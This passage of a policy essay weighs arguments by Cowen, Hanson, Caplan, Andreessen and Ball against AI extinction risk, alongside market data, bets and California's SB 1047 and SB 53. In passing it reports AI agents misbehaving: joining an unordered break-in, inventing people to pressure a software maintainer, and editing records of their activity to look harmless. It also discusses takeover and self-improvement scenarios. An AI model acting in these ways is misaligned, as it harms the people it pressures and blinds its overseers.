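The test only partly supports Cowen's position, because low interest rates are evidence against an AI boom as much as against an AI disaster, and Cowen called AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance". He can partly avoid this problem by expecting only moderate growth. In a post on Marginal Revolution, his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok associates the two of them with an optimistic scenario in which growth rises to 4.1% a year. At a curvature of 1, this would add only about two percentage points to the interest rate.

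Interest rates are also a poor measure of the risks most worriers have in mind. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, is about 0.35% a year, which would add roughly a third of a percentage point to the real rate. Rates move by that much for many ordinary reasons. Alexander's 33% over the same period would add about 1.3 points. The absence of very high rates is therefore evidence that investors do not expect near-certain doom, but it doesn't show whether they see a 10% risk or none.

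Critics of the research also doubted that prices would reflect the beliefs of a well-informed minority. Investors who expected powerful AI soon would buy shares in chip and cloud companies, which offer larger gains than a bet on interest rates. The many investors who disagreed would take the other side of their trades.

### The challenge of September 2026

Cowen renewed his challenge after the Hugging Face break-in, when some commentators spoke of an AI takeover within months. In his column he accused them of repeating the overreactions to DDT, the Y2K bug, nuclear power and Covid. He considers all four real problems that frightened people exaggerated. He asked anyone worried to estimate the costs of AI to cybersecurity over the next year or two, preferably as a percentage of GDP.

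This is consistent with his 2023 essay, in which he accepted that people can make short-term predictions. But it changes the subject from extinction, which the people he was criticising feared. A fair estimate of next year's losses from hacking would be almost no help in judging that risk.

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen gave some figures, several of them from an AI model. Large cybersecurity companies lost $65 billion to $80 billion in the days after the break-in became public, about 8% to 10% of their combined value, and had recovered most of it by early September. He suggested that the fall would have been larger if AI were about to do "truly terrible things". He told worriers to "Pick your market prices!" and was "extremely skeptical" of anyone who thought a danger was too big to show up in any price.

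Cowen (2026) also looked at insurers, reporting in *How are the market valuations for the U.S* that two funds that hold American insurance shares rose by 12.0% and 14.1% between 1 May and 3 September, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose by 7.3%. In mid-September, in *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices*, Cowen (2026) quoted the journalist Callum Williams's point that cybersecurity shares had moved much more in 2020–22 and 2022–23, when nobody took the moves as a sign of extinction risk. Cowen called this "hardly the final word" and said he was more pessimistic than the numbers suggested.

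Each of these prices is a flawed measure of danger. More hacking can hurt a security company by discrediting its products or help it by bringing in customers. Insurers can do well in a more dangerous world if they refuse to cover the danger, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as retreating from AI risks. The price of cyber insurance is the most direct measure of the three, and *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) found it still falling in October, despite warnings from the head of JPMorgan. That is some evidence against large losses in the near future, though again only losses from hacking.

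Cowen asked people worried about AI extinction whether they would cite these share prices if the companies had lost 90% of their value. Most surely would, so the absence of a collapse must count a little against extinction. How much it counts depends on how likely a collapse was. For example, someone might put the chance of extinction at 10%, and think a collapse by now was 20% likely if extinction is coming and 1% likely if it is not. Since no collapse has occurred, that person should lower the estimate to about 8.2%.

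Most investors also seem to have made no judgment about extinction that prices could reflect. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked an analyst at the rating agency S&P whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and he answered "No." Another analyst thought that talk of doom was good for AI companies, because frightened governments and businesses would feel obliged to buy AI to defend themselves. If so, fear of AI could push up the companies' share prices.

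Cowen's own premise further weakens his market argument. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, then investors can't either, and market prices don't reflect any knowledge of whether it will kill everyone. He can still use the argument to test whether worriers mean what they say, but to use it as evidence that the danger is small, he has to concede that the long-run effects are partly foreseeable.

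### Yglesias's answer

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, took up the challenge on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). He reported that people who worry about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia stock, which he did at a profit, and to take a job at Anthropic that paid partly in shares, which he did not. Some recommended options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises sharply.

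He explained this by dividing their view into two claims, that AI will become enormously powerful and that there is a real chance it will then kill everyone. They base their politics on the second claim but their investments on the first. Suppose AI will either triple the value of shares or cause extinction. Investors can spend their money only if they survive, and in that case their shares will have tripled. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 5% should therefore make much the same investments as one who puts it at 50%, and nobody can tell from share prices which of them is right. For an investor, Yglesias wrote, the opposite of the worriers' view is that AI is "all a bubble".

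Aschenbrenner's career shows that someone can be deeply worried about AI, invest according to his beliefs, and lose a fortune for reasons unrelated to whether AI is safe. In 2023 he told Cowen that AGI would be "the most powerful weapon man has ever created", and he later founded Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI. Cowen mentioned in his August column that the fund had lost $35 billion in two weeks in July.

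Yglesias conceded that it is "a little embarrassing" for worriers that their position is so hard to tell from optimism, and he predicted that his answer would not satisfy Cowen. Cowen would have some reason to be dissatisfied. The answer works for an AI that makes everyone rich until it suddenly kills them, but worriers who expect years of visible damage first should be able to name something that will fall in price. Those who expect a sudden end cannot point to such a price, so they have to defend their forecast with arguments about how AI systems behave.

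## Robin Hanson, Bryan Caplan and Marc Andreessen: the extinction story is too improbable or untestable

Robin Hanson, Cowen's fellow economist at George Mason University, has long argued about how advanced AI would behave, and he finds the usual extinction story wildly improbable. Bryan Caplan, another economist there, has bet money that it is false. Marc Andreessen, the investor whose manifesto prompted Buterin's reply, calls it confused and untestable.

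Hanson thinks AI will probably speed up economic growth more than any earlier invention. Caplan has compared it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change much. Andreessen thinks it may be the best thing civilisation has ever made. None of them describes a class of catastrophes that would justify strong precautions in advance, so the verdict for all three is "no exception used".

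### What a sudden takeover requires

Hanson set out his position in *AI Risk, Again* (Hanson 2023), posted on 3 March, shortly before the letter asking for a pause. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If past trends continue, he expects it to go through a transition at some point in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade, after which it will double every few months. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of this transition.

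Hanson expects people to do well in such a world because they already live among large organisations, which he considers "super-intelligences" of a kind. Their leaders enrich themselves at the expense of owners and customers, but competition keeps the losses tolerable. He thinks people could bear losses two or four times as large from ventures run by AI. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a military coup, but the rest of the world would carry on as long as each venture was a small part of it.

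Extinction becomes a danger if one venture outgrows everything else. Worriers call this "foom", a sudden explosion in which an AI improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson objects that this story needs many things to go wrong together. He lists them in that post and in an essay the following month, Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023):

- A small project finds a way for its AI to improve itself far faster than before, across a very wide range of tasks.
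- The project keeps its rivals from using the discovery while its AI grows.
- The AI manages the enormous problem of coordinating its own parts.
- The AI is an agent with its own plans and goals, and not just a tool.
- Its goals change radically as it grows, although it behaved well in earlier tests.
- Its owners fail to notice the change, or notice too late to stop it.

Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent".

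If each of the six steps has a 40% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is only 0.4%, even though no single step looks far-fetched. If each has an 80% chance, the total is 26%. Multiplying the steps therefore produces a low estimate only for someone who already doubts them. The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* also estimates the risk claim by claim, and its figure is far higher than Hanson's.

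Some of the steps look more likely than they did in 2023. Hanson wrote then that the new chatbots were "especially unlike" the systems people feared, which would be broadly capable agents that improve themselves and hide their intentions. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents cooperated in a break-in that nobody had ordered. If someone gave every step a 40% chance and now treats it as certain that advanced AI will be an agent, their total rises from 0.4% to 1%.

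### Steps that rise and fall together

The standard objection to this kind of estimate is that the steps are correlated. For example, Hanson says that sudden leaps in technology are rare, and that technologies that improve many abilities at once are rare too. A comment on *What are reasonable AI fears?*, a forum post that shared his essay, argues that the two are correlated, since an AI that could improve itself might well produce both.

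Correlation between the steps can make a large difference to the total. Suppose there is a 10% chance that machine intelligence is easy to improve, in which case each of the six steps is 90% likely. If it is hard to improve, each step is 35% likely. Each step then has an overall chance of about 40%, and multiplying the six chances together again gives 0.4%. The correct total is about 5.5%, because almost all of the risk comes from the case in which machine intelligence is easy to improve and all six steps are therefore likely.

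Hanson could reply that his estimate already allows for this. But he gives a total without a probability for each step, so readers can't check how he combined the steps.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's March post, questions whether he should use economic history at all. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York could kill everyone on Earth, people would study the explosion, not past changes in the rate of economic growth. It calls for the same approach to AI, which means examining what a system much more intelligent than any organisation could do. It argues that such a system could build its own economy, so competition from other companies would not restrain it.

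In the comments, apparently Hanson himself replied that this assumes what is in dispute. He argued that an AI becomes that intelligent only after it has exploded in power, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners missed the early stages. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines an AI that is all-powerful from the start, but it also shows how much of Hanson's case depends on the owners noticing those early stages.

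Another commenter argued that AI companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic cut-off that would stop training when a model acquired them, and that businesses routinely sell software full of bugs. Hanson appears to have replied that companies track their revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. Companies would then notice an AI that served customers badly, but they would miss one that served them well until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

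The July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute gives some support to both sides, because staff were late to notice what the agent had done but contained it quickly once they did.

### Disasters without a sudden takeover

Even if Hanson is right about foom, his estimate of "much less than one percent" covers only one route to extinction. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes another, in which AI systems slowly gain power and resources because they are better than people at getting them. This route doesn't require a project to make a secret discovery or a single AI to outgrow the world.

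In the Quillette essay, Hanson describes a violent version, a "grabby" revolution in which many AIs and their allies seize other people's property and most humans die by violence or starve. He doesn't think this kind of danger is unique to AI, because workers today could kill all retirees and take their savings. He argues that the threat of punishment restrains them more than kindness does, and that anyone who starts such a revolution also has to fear becoming a victim of the next one.

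The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks, because workers have a selfish reason to protect the old. They expect to be old themselves, but no AI expects to become human. Hanson's point about later revolutions is stronger, since AIs might also want secure property. But they could respect one another's property and still take humans' property, just as European settlers in America had strict property laws and took the land of the people who already lived there.

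Hanson would extend liability law to cover AI failures that hurt outsiders, and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. Like Howell's proposals, this can't compensate anyone after extinction. He opposes slowing AI down and accuses people who worry about AI risk of what amounts to Pascal's mugging. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that most of them put the risk at 5% or more.

Even if the chance of extinction were 0.1%, the expected loss at Posner's valuation would be $600 billion, enough to justify a good deal of safety research. Hanson's case therefore can't rest on low probability alone, and he offers the two further arguments it needs.

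One objection is that a pause might end progress rather than postpone it. He blames regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios for holding back nuclear power for 70 years, and says he has seen vague fears stop other promising technologies. This is a serious objection to a broad moratorium, though it hardly applies to research.

Hanson also argues that early safety work is mostly wasted. Someone in 1500 could have done little to control twentieth-century weapons, and Hanson thought people in 2023 knew just as little about future AI. He made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), saying that people would understand the problem better later. But he wrote that work on control is most effective when it draws on "actual experience with concrete fielded systems". Researchers can now study how agents have evaded their limits, so by Hanson's own standard, the case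 for waiting is weaker than it was in 2023.

### Fear of AI as fear of descendants

Hanson also has a theory about why people are so afraid of AI. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson 2023), posted in April, begins with three assumptions that don't mention AI: human culture is very flexible, it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that pace is likely to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

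Hanson argues that if a decade comes to bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now, people alive today may live alongside descendants who hold very different values and far more power. He concludes that the future was never going to be "aligned" with present values, with or without AI. The older generation could hope to retire peacefully on its investments, but he warns that even this is uncertain at that pace of change.

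He thinks chatbots endanger progress by giving the public an unusually clear view of such a future. He argues that people would have voted against most changes if they had seen them clearly in advance, as they did with nuclear energy in the 1970s.

Hanson used a similar argument against the best-known recent case for extinction. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime advocates of halting advanced AI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied on the same day. He summarises their argument as follows:

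1. The way a mind was trained tells people little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, nobody could have predicted from human evolution that people would enjoy ice cream or sex with contraception.
2. People therefore cannot predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful.
3. Whatever the AIs want, they will usually get more of it by killing everyone.

Hanson objects that this argument proves "way too much". Selection and training will also shape future humans, so by the same reasoning people should expect their own descendants to kill anyone weaker. He also doubts the claims that training reveals nothing about an AI's later behaviour and that people lose all influence over it after an early stage. People might instead have a long period in which they could reward some behaviour and discourage the rest.

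Two readers of a forum copy of the review disagreed about the first step. Falk Lieder thought the tastes in the book's examples were predictable, because evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things like sugar, and crude detectors also respond to imitations. If he is right, developers could foresee some failures and prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. If so, developers might know that training will misfire but not how.

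Hanson's comparison is useful against anyone who thinks a change in values is enough to prove extinction, but it does less to show that extinction is unlikely. Descendants with strange values would still be human, so their arrival would not be an extinction. A reader of the April post noted that Hanson had not clearly listed "all humans die" as a difference between the two futures.

Hanson answers that anyone who fears AIs more than human descendants must believe the descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations. "Ask yourself how sure you are of that," he writes. There are good reasons to be fairly sure. However strange their culture, human descendants would need air, water, food and a tolerable temperature, and children would need adults to raise them. They could be cruel to their elders, but unlike an AI, they would have to keep the planet fit for human life.

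### Caplan's bets on the end of the world

Caplan has written much less than Hanson about why AI will not kill everyone. He calls Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful" and prefers to bet against it. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms the two men agreed on in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

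Caplan wins the bet if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", even if AI has killed 99% of humanity. He also wins if a person deliberately uses AI to end the world, so the bet does not cover the terrorist scenario that worries Noah Smith.

Paying the pessimist first avoids the problem of collecting after extinction, but it also turns the bet into a loan. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan wrote that he saw it mainly as a bet that real rates would stay below that level. Even a pessimist certain of doom would do better to spend his own savings or borrow elsewhere at a lower rate, if he could, because other lenders couldn't collect after extinction either.

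Caplan had never lost a public bet, and according to the bet's terms, Yudkowsky accepted in the hope of exploiting this talent to keep the world from ending. The wager is therefore a poor measure of how likely either man thought extinction was.

Nobody else took up the offer until 2026, when the AI pessimist Greg Colbourn accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) noted that he would now double his money in under four years, which is a real interest rate of at least 19%. He had never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy his last years, and he took this as a sign of insincerity. The objection to Cowen's similar challenge applies here too, since a pessimist who is far from certain of doom would expect to repay the loan, and hardly anyone would want to borrow at 19%.

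The 2030 deadline also limits what the bets can show. Nobody would be alive to see Caplan lose, and if he wins, the result will count against people who expected extinction within a few years but not against those who expected it in the 2040s.

Caplan explained his reasons more fully in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, where he said he was sceptical that AI would "do anything dramatic anytime soon". Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the world economy for better or worse, wins $5,000 if Caplan accepts that one of several dramatic changes, such as a fourfold rise in world output, has plausibly happened by the end of 2044.

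Caplan's expectation of slow progress has done badly in a fourth bet, in which he wagered against the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that AI would not be able to pass Caplan's exams by 2029. Traders on a play-money forecasting site gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a listing on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

The pace of AI does not seem to have changed Caplan's mind about extinction. In the 2026 post, he conceded that AI had developed "much faster than most people expected" since 2017 and that a pessimist should now feel more confident of winning, but he wrote that he still scoffs at the prospect of extinction.

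An AI that can pass an economics exam is not necessarily dangerous, so Caplan can lose his bet with Barnett and still expect, without contradiction, to win his bet with Yudkowsky. But his main stated reason for calm about AI was that it would take decades to have large effects. The faster AI improves, the weaker that reason becomes, and he has not offered another.

### Andreessen's category error

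Andreessen published "Why AI will save the world" in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, such as asking what the number seven weighs. Andreessen argues that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

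Andreessen is right that AI did not evolve to struggle for survival, so nobody should assume that it has an animal's fear of death or lust for power. But a machine can pursue a goal, in the sense that matters here, without being alive. Unlike a toaster, a chess program chooses between actions. It has no desire to win, yet it reliably chooses moves that lead to victory, and an opponent who ignored this would lose.

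The UK institute's agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer because that helped it finish its task. The effect on the maintainer was the same whether or not the agent "wanted" anything. The serious argument for extinction risk relies on instrumental convergence, which does not require AI to hate people.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has made a better version of Andreessen's point, which a reader quoted under the forum copy of Hanson's review. Breeders made dogs gentle by controlling which ones reproduced. Boudry argues that developers and customers similarly decide which AI systems survive, and that they prefer friendly ones, so AI is still a domesticated species.

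This at least gives a reason to expect good behaviour, but breeders can select only for what they see and reward. AI companies also reward agents for completing difficult tasks, and an agent that breaks rules to complete one may look successful until somebody checks its methods.

In critical notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs noticed that Andreessen's description of AI changes with his purpose. Andreessen says every child will have a tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but when he discusses the dangers, he says AI is only code and has no inner life. Andreessen could answer that a tutor may act patiently without feeling anything. But a machine may also act dangerously without feeling anything, so fearing that it will would not be a category error.

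Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complains that Andreessen promised to judge the argument on its merits and then spent most of the section on the people who make it. Andreessen compares them to the alliance behind Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen also suspects AI companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, and he calls the movement an apocalyptic cult. These accusations, like the charge of technopanic from Thierer and his co-authors, do not answer the worriers' argument.

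### Whether anyone can test the hypothesis

Andreessen's other main objection is that the fear of extinction is "non-scientific". He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. He says he mostly gets no answer except that nobody can prove extinction won't happen.

These are fair questions, and the last is particularly useful because a government that wanted to restrict AI only when it became dangerous would need to answer it. Some people who worry about extinction do make their view hard to disprove. If they treat an AI's misbehavior as evidence of danger and its good behavior as a possible attempt to hide its intentions, no test result can reassure them.

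But researchers can test the steps that might lead to extinction, as Broughel's standard requires. The case for extinction risk would weaken if, as agents became more capable, they less often deceived their operators or resisted being switched off, even when they could not tell they were being watched.

Andreessen's own view can also be tested. If AI has no goals and people control it "like any other technology", we would not expect agents to conceal their activity from the people running them. One of the institute's agents edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This counts against his view, though it falls far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

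Andreessen also doesn't apply the demand for a test to his own forecasts. He writes that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it, and he wants America to build as fast as possible to prevent that. Nobody can test this in advance either. It may still be a good reason to act, because people often have to make decisions about events that happen only once. A claim that nobody can test may also be true, so someone who finds the evidence for extinction inconclusive has reason to be uncertain about the risk but not to dismiss it as zero.

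### Whether Andreessen would allow any precaution

In October 2023 Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* quotes his list of enemies, which he says are "not bad people—but rather bad ideas". He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades, under names that include "existential risk" and "Precautionary Principle". Those names also include sustainability, technology ethics and risk management.

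Andreessen bases the accusation of murder on the lives AI could save. He expects it to prevent deaths from causes such as disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he holds people who slow it down responsible for the deaths that follow. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped there and left out the list.

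Andreessen's argument would have been an ordinary cost-benefit argument, and a strong one, if he had also counted the deaths that delay might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points or more. The argument therefore depends on the probability of extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should oppose the delay, while someone who thinks a year of safety work could cut the risk from 10% to 9% should support it.

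Andreessen's June essay contains no catastrophe exception. The closest it comes is its discussion of AI use by criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, the only one of his five AI risks that he accepts as real. He wants the authorities to enforce existing laws, which already forbid people to make biological weapons, and to ban new harmful uses as they appear. He also wants governments and companies to make "major efforts" to use AI for defence against cyberattacks, disease and terrorism.

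That programme overlaps with Buterin's defensive acceleration and could reduce some catastrophic risks. But Andreessen would not restrict AI development at all. He wants large companies and startups to build as fast and aggressively as they can, and no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever". Buterin also wants a way to pause development, but Andreessen sees no need for one because he dismisses the danger from superintelligence as a category error.

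Andreessen's best argument against control resembles Thierer's and would still apply if he were wrong about the danger. He writes that AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by" and that stopping its spread would take a world government that monitored every computer. That may be true of small models but is less convincing for systems that need the largest data centres.

Andreessen's firm still promotes both essays. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. It has also reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary describing his explanation of why fears of existential catastrophe are "misplaced". The January repost came six months before the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it does not show what he thinks of that event.

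Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of Reason, shares Andreessen's hostility to the precautionary principle. In a Reason article against Hawaii's AI bill, he endorsed Thierer's proposal to treat algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and to rely on "actual evidence of harm". The article does not discuss extinction, so it gives no basis for saying how he classifies that risk or whether he thinks the rule should also apply to a harm that would leave nobody to examine the evidence.

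## What the critics said about laws aimed only at catastrophe

Most AI laws deal with many harms at once, so critics can reject one without revealing what they think about extinction. California's SB 1047 was a closer test of their views on extinction because it covered only the largest AI models and only mass casualties or very expensive damage. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

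### From a declaration of safety to reasonable care

The final bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. They would also have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that developers only had to take reasonable care, the usual standard in common law, and did not have to prove anything.

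The first version, from February 2024, was closer to the strong precautionary principle. Before training a covered model, a developer had to declare it safe or meet nine requirements, such as protecting it from theft. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked during the debate at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, was an early opponent. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he objected that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety could go to jail for perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed perjury and the supposed duty to guarantee safety among four points that opponents had misrepresented. Legislators still amended the bill, partly to meet such objections. A critic could have rejected the first version on principle and accepted the last, because it required reasonable care, which drivers already have to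 take.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 show that a governor can reject a safety bill without dismissing the danger. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than where people would use them. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe at all that Newsom thought the bill too narrow, and suspected a political calculation.

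*SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a forum post, lists possible grounds for opposing the bill. An opponent might deny that there are significant near-term risks, accept the risks but object to the liability, prefer another remedy, or expect the bill to fail or backfire. Only the first of these reasons is a claim about the danger itself.

### Thierer, Cowen and Andreessen's firm

Thierer welcomed the veto the next day in the R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*. He wrote that the bill rested on fears of "hypothetical harms" and set an arbitrary threshold. He thought governments should regulate what AI systems do in the world rather than their underlying capabilities. He pointed out that agencies already oversee the AI in aircraft, medicines and cars, and that injured people can sue.

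This fits with his placing superintelligence outside the exception, because his test requires a "tangible" harm, not a hypothetical one. But he called everything in the bill hypothetical, including weapons that terrorists might make with AI's help. None of the three agencies he named as examples would oversee a general-purpose model that explains how to make a pathogen. Lawsuits would not help much either. Ball, who also opposed the bill, later mocked the idea that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic is enough: "I look forward to suing them."

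The evidence on Cowen is thinner and mostly second-hand. His blog linked to Ball's first attack on the bill, but that doesn't show that he agreed with it. According to the forum copy of *Guide to SB 1047*, Cowen and Ball both warned that new regulators look for more things to regulate. That objection is consistent with giving forecasts of doom little weight, but someone who expected doom could also make it.

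Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and hundreds of startups sent an open letter against the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the industry predicted innovation would suffer if the law regulated how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition matches Andreessen's demand that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers, but a firm that invests in AI has a financial reason to oppose such a bill whatever its founder believes about extinction.

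Few startups spend $100 million on training one model, so the bill would have affected most of them only indirectly. Many small companies build on models that larger ones release for anyone to download, and in his reply to Mowshowitz, Ball said he thought the first draft would make such releases unworkable.

### Buterin and Mowshowitz

Buterin supported SB 1047, although he too values open models and distrusts concentrated power. A Japanese report, bitbank's *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, says he liked how the bill separated critical harms from AI's other bad effects. He thought its medium-term aim was to require safety testing and ban the release of any model found to have world-threatening abilities.

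One would expect that from somebody who places AI extinction risk inside the exception. It also gives some support to the opponents' fear that a modest law would grow into a stricter one, since one reason Buterin backed the bill was that he expected it to lead to something stronger.

Mowshowitz defended the bill from its first draft onward, which also fits his classification. He and Ball agree about housing and nuclear power but read the bill differently. Mowshowitz assumed that officials and courts would apply the law with common sense. Ball replied that officials often stretch the laws they have, and that anyone who has tried to build an American nuclear plant knows how literally officials can enforce them.

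Ball also wrote that he and Mowshowitz disagree "profoundly" about existential risk, and that this larger disagreement was behind their dispute over the bill. Few opponents have been as open about that connection.

### Dean Ball: misuse is a real danger, a rogue AI an unlikely one

Ball was later the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, and in 2026 he joined OpenAI. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or perhaps 90%. He thought the odds of an AI turning on humanity were "quite low", though not zero, but he called catastrophic misuse "a real threat model, obviously".

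He doubts the rogue AI scenario because he thinks an AI that wanted power would go into business. He argues that companies have been the most successful conquerors of the modern era, that war is expensive, and that intelligent agents tend to prefer deals that benefit both sides. He also thinks it will take decades to connect AI to enough physical machinery for it to do what people fear. The first argument resembles Noah Smith's and has the same weakness, since trade appeals to an AI only while people have something it needs. Slow progress in connecting AI to machinery would only postpone the danger.

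Ball does not treat catastrophes as a separate class, so the closest verdict is "no exception used". He believes democratic governments should mostly react to problems, and that even 60% or 70% confidence in a view of the future is too little to justify imposing policy on everyone. He does allow early action against a well-defined threat, as when governments set standards for new forms of encryption because they knew that quantum computers would break the old ones. He thinks biosecurity and cybersecurity are partly like that. Whether a danger meets his condition depends on how well people understand it, regardless of its size.

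In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball called the veto wise because the bill tried to do too much. Besides liability and safety plans, the bill included customer checks for data centres, a new auditing industry with its own regulator, and a public computing facility. He suggested taking up audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately. On a Lawfare podcast, he described transparency about safety plans as one of the bill's good ideas.

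By 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his mind partly because o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering, persuaded him that dangerous abilities were closer than he had thought. But OpenAI released that model on 12 September 2024, more than two weeks before he praised the veto of SB 1047. Greater urgency was therefore not enough to make him support that bill, and the narrower contents of SB 53 must have mattered too.

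Ball would also accept rules requiring companies to publish how they intend their models to behave, and checks on who buys large amounts of computing power. He prefers private auditors, whom the government would license and inspect, to a single state regulator. He argues that teachers, actors and therapists whose jobs AI threatens would press a state regulator to protect them, which would distract it from catastrophes.

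The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what policies would make sense for someone who was very worried about such threats. Ball answered that guarding against a rogue AI would require governments to treat computing power like uranium, with an enormous loss of liberty. Wiblin, who puts that risk at around 10%, disagreed. He thought that at that level less drastic steps could help, including research into how models work, transparency rules and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of these would be useful in a wide range of futures. The two still disagreed widely about the probability but supported many of the same measures.

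### The transparency laws

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The new law dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm covered** | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Injury to 50 or more people, or $1 billion in damage |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with revenue of $500 million or more |
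| **Main duty** | Follow a safety plan and take reasonable care | Publish a safety framework and report on testing |
| **Time to report an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Consequences** | Liability for catastrophic harm | Civil penalties of up to $1 million |

The figures for harm and revenue under SB 53 come from MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. An accident that injures 50 people falls far short of extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still support such a law because they worry about cyberattacks or homemade viruses.

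The libertarian Reason Foundation more or less supported SB 53. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called the law a better first step than SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiment and gives the state information about risks "as they emerge". This argument is based on resilience and does not require an exception for catastrophe.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that technology companies were still quietly resisting the bill, even without the liability rules. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* argued that small laws grow, citing California's housing rules as a warning. These objections are hard to answer by weakening a bill, because they concern what legislators might do next.

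Weakening the bill also made it harder to learn from early signs of trouble. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The amendments also kept the public from seeing risk assessments of models that companies use internally, and state officials receive only confidential summaries. Broughel and Smith both count on small failures to reveal a danger in time, and near misses are the failures people can learn from with the least harm. The exemption for internal models matters too, because the agents that caused trouble in July 2026 were still being tested.

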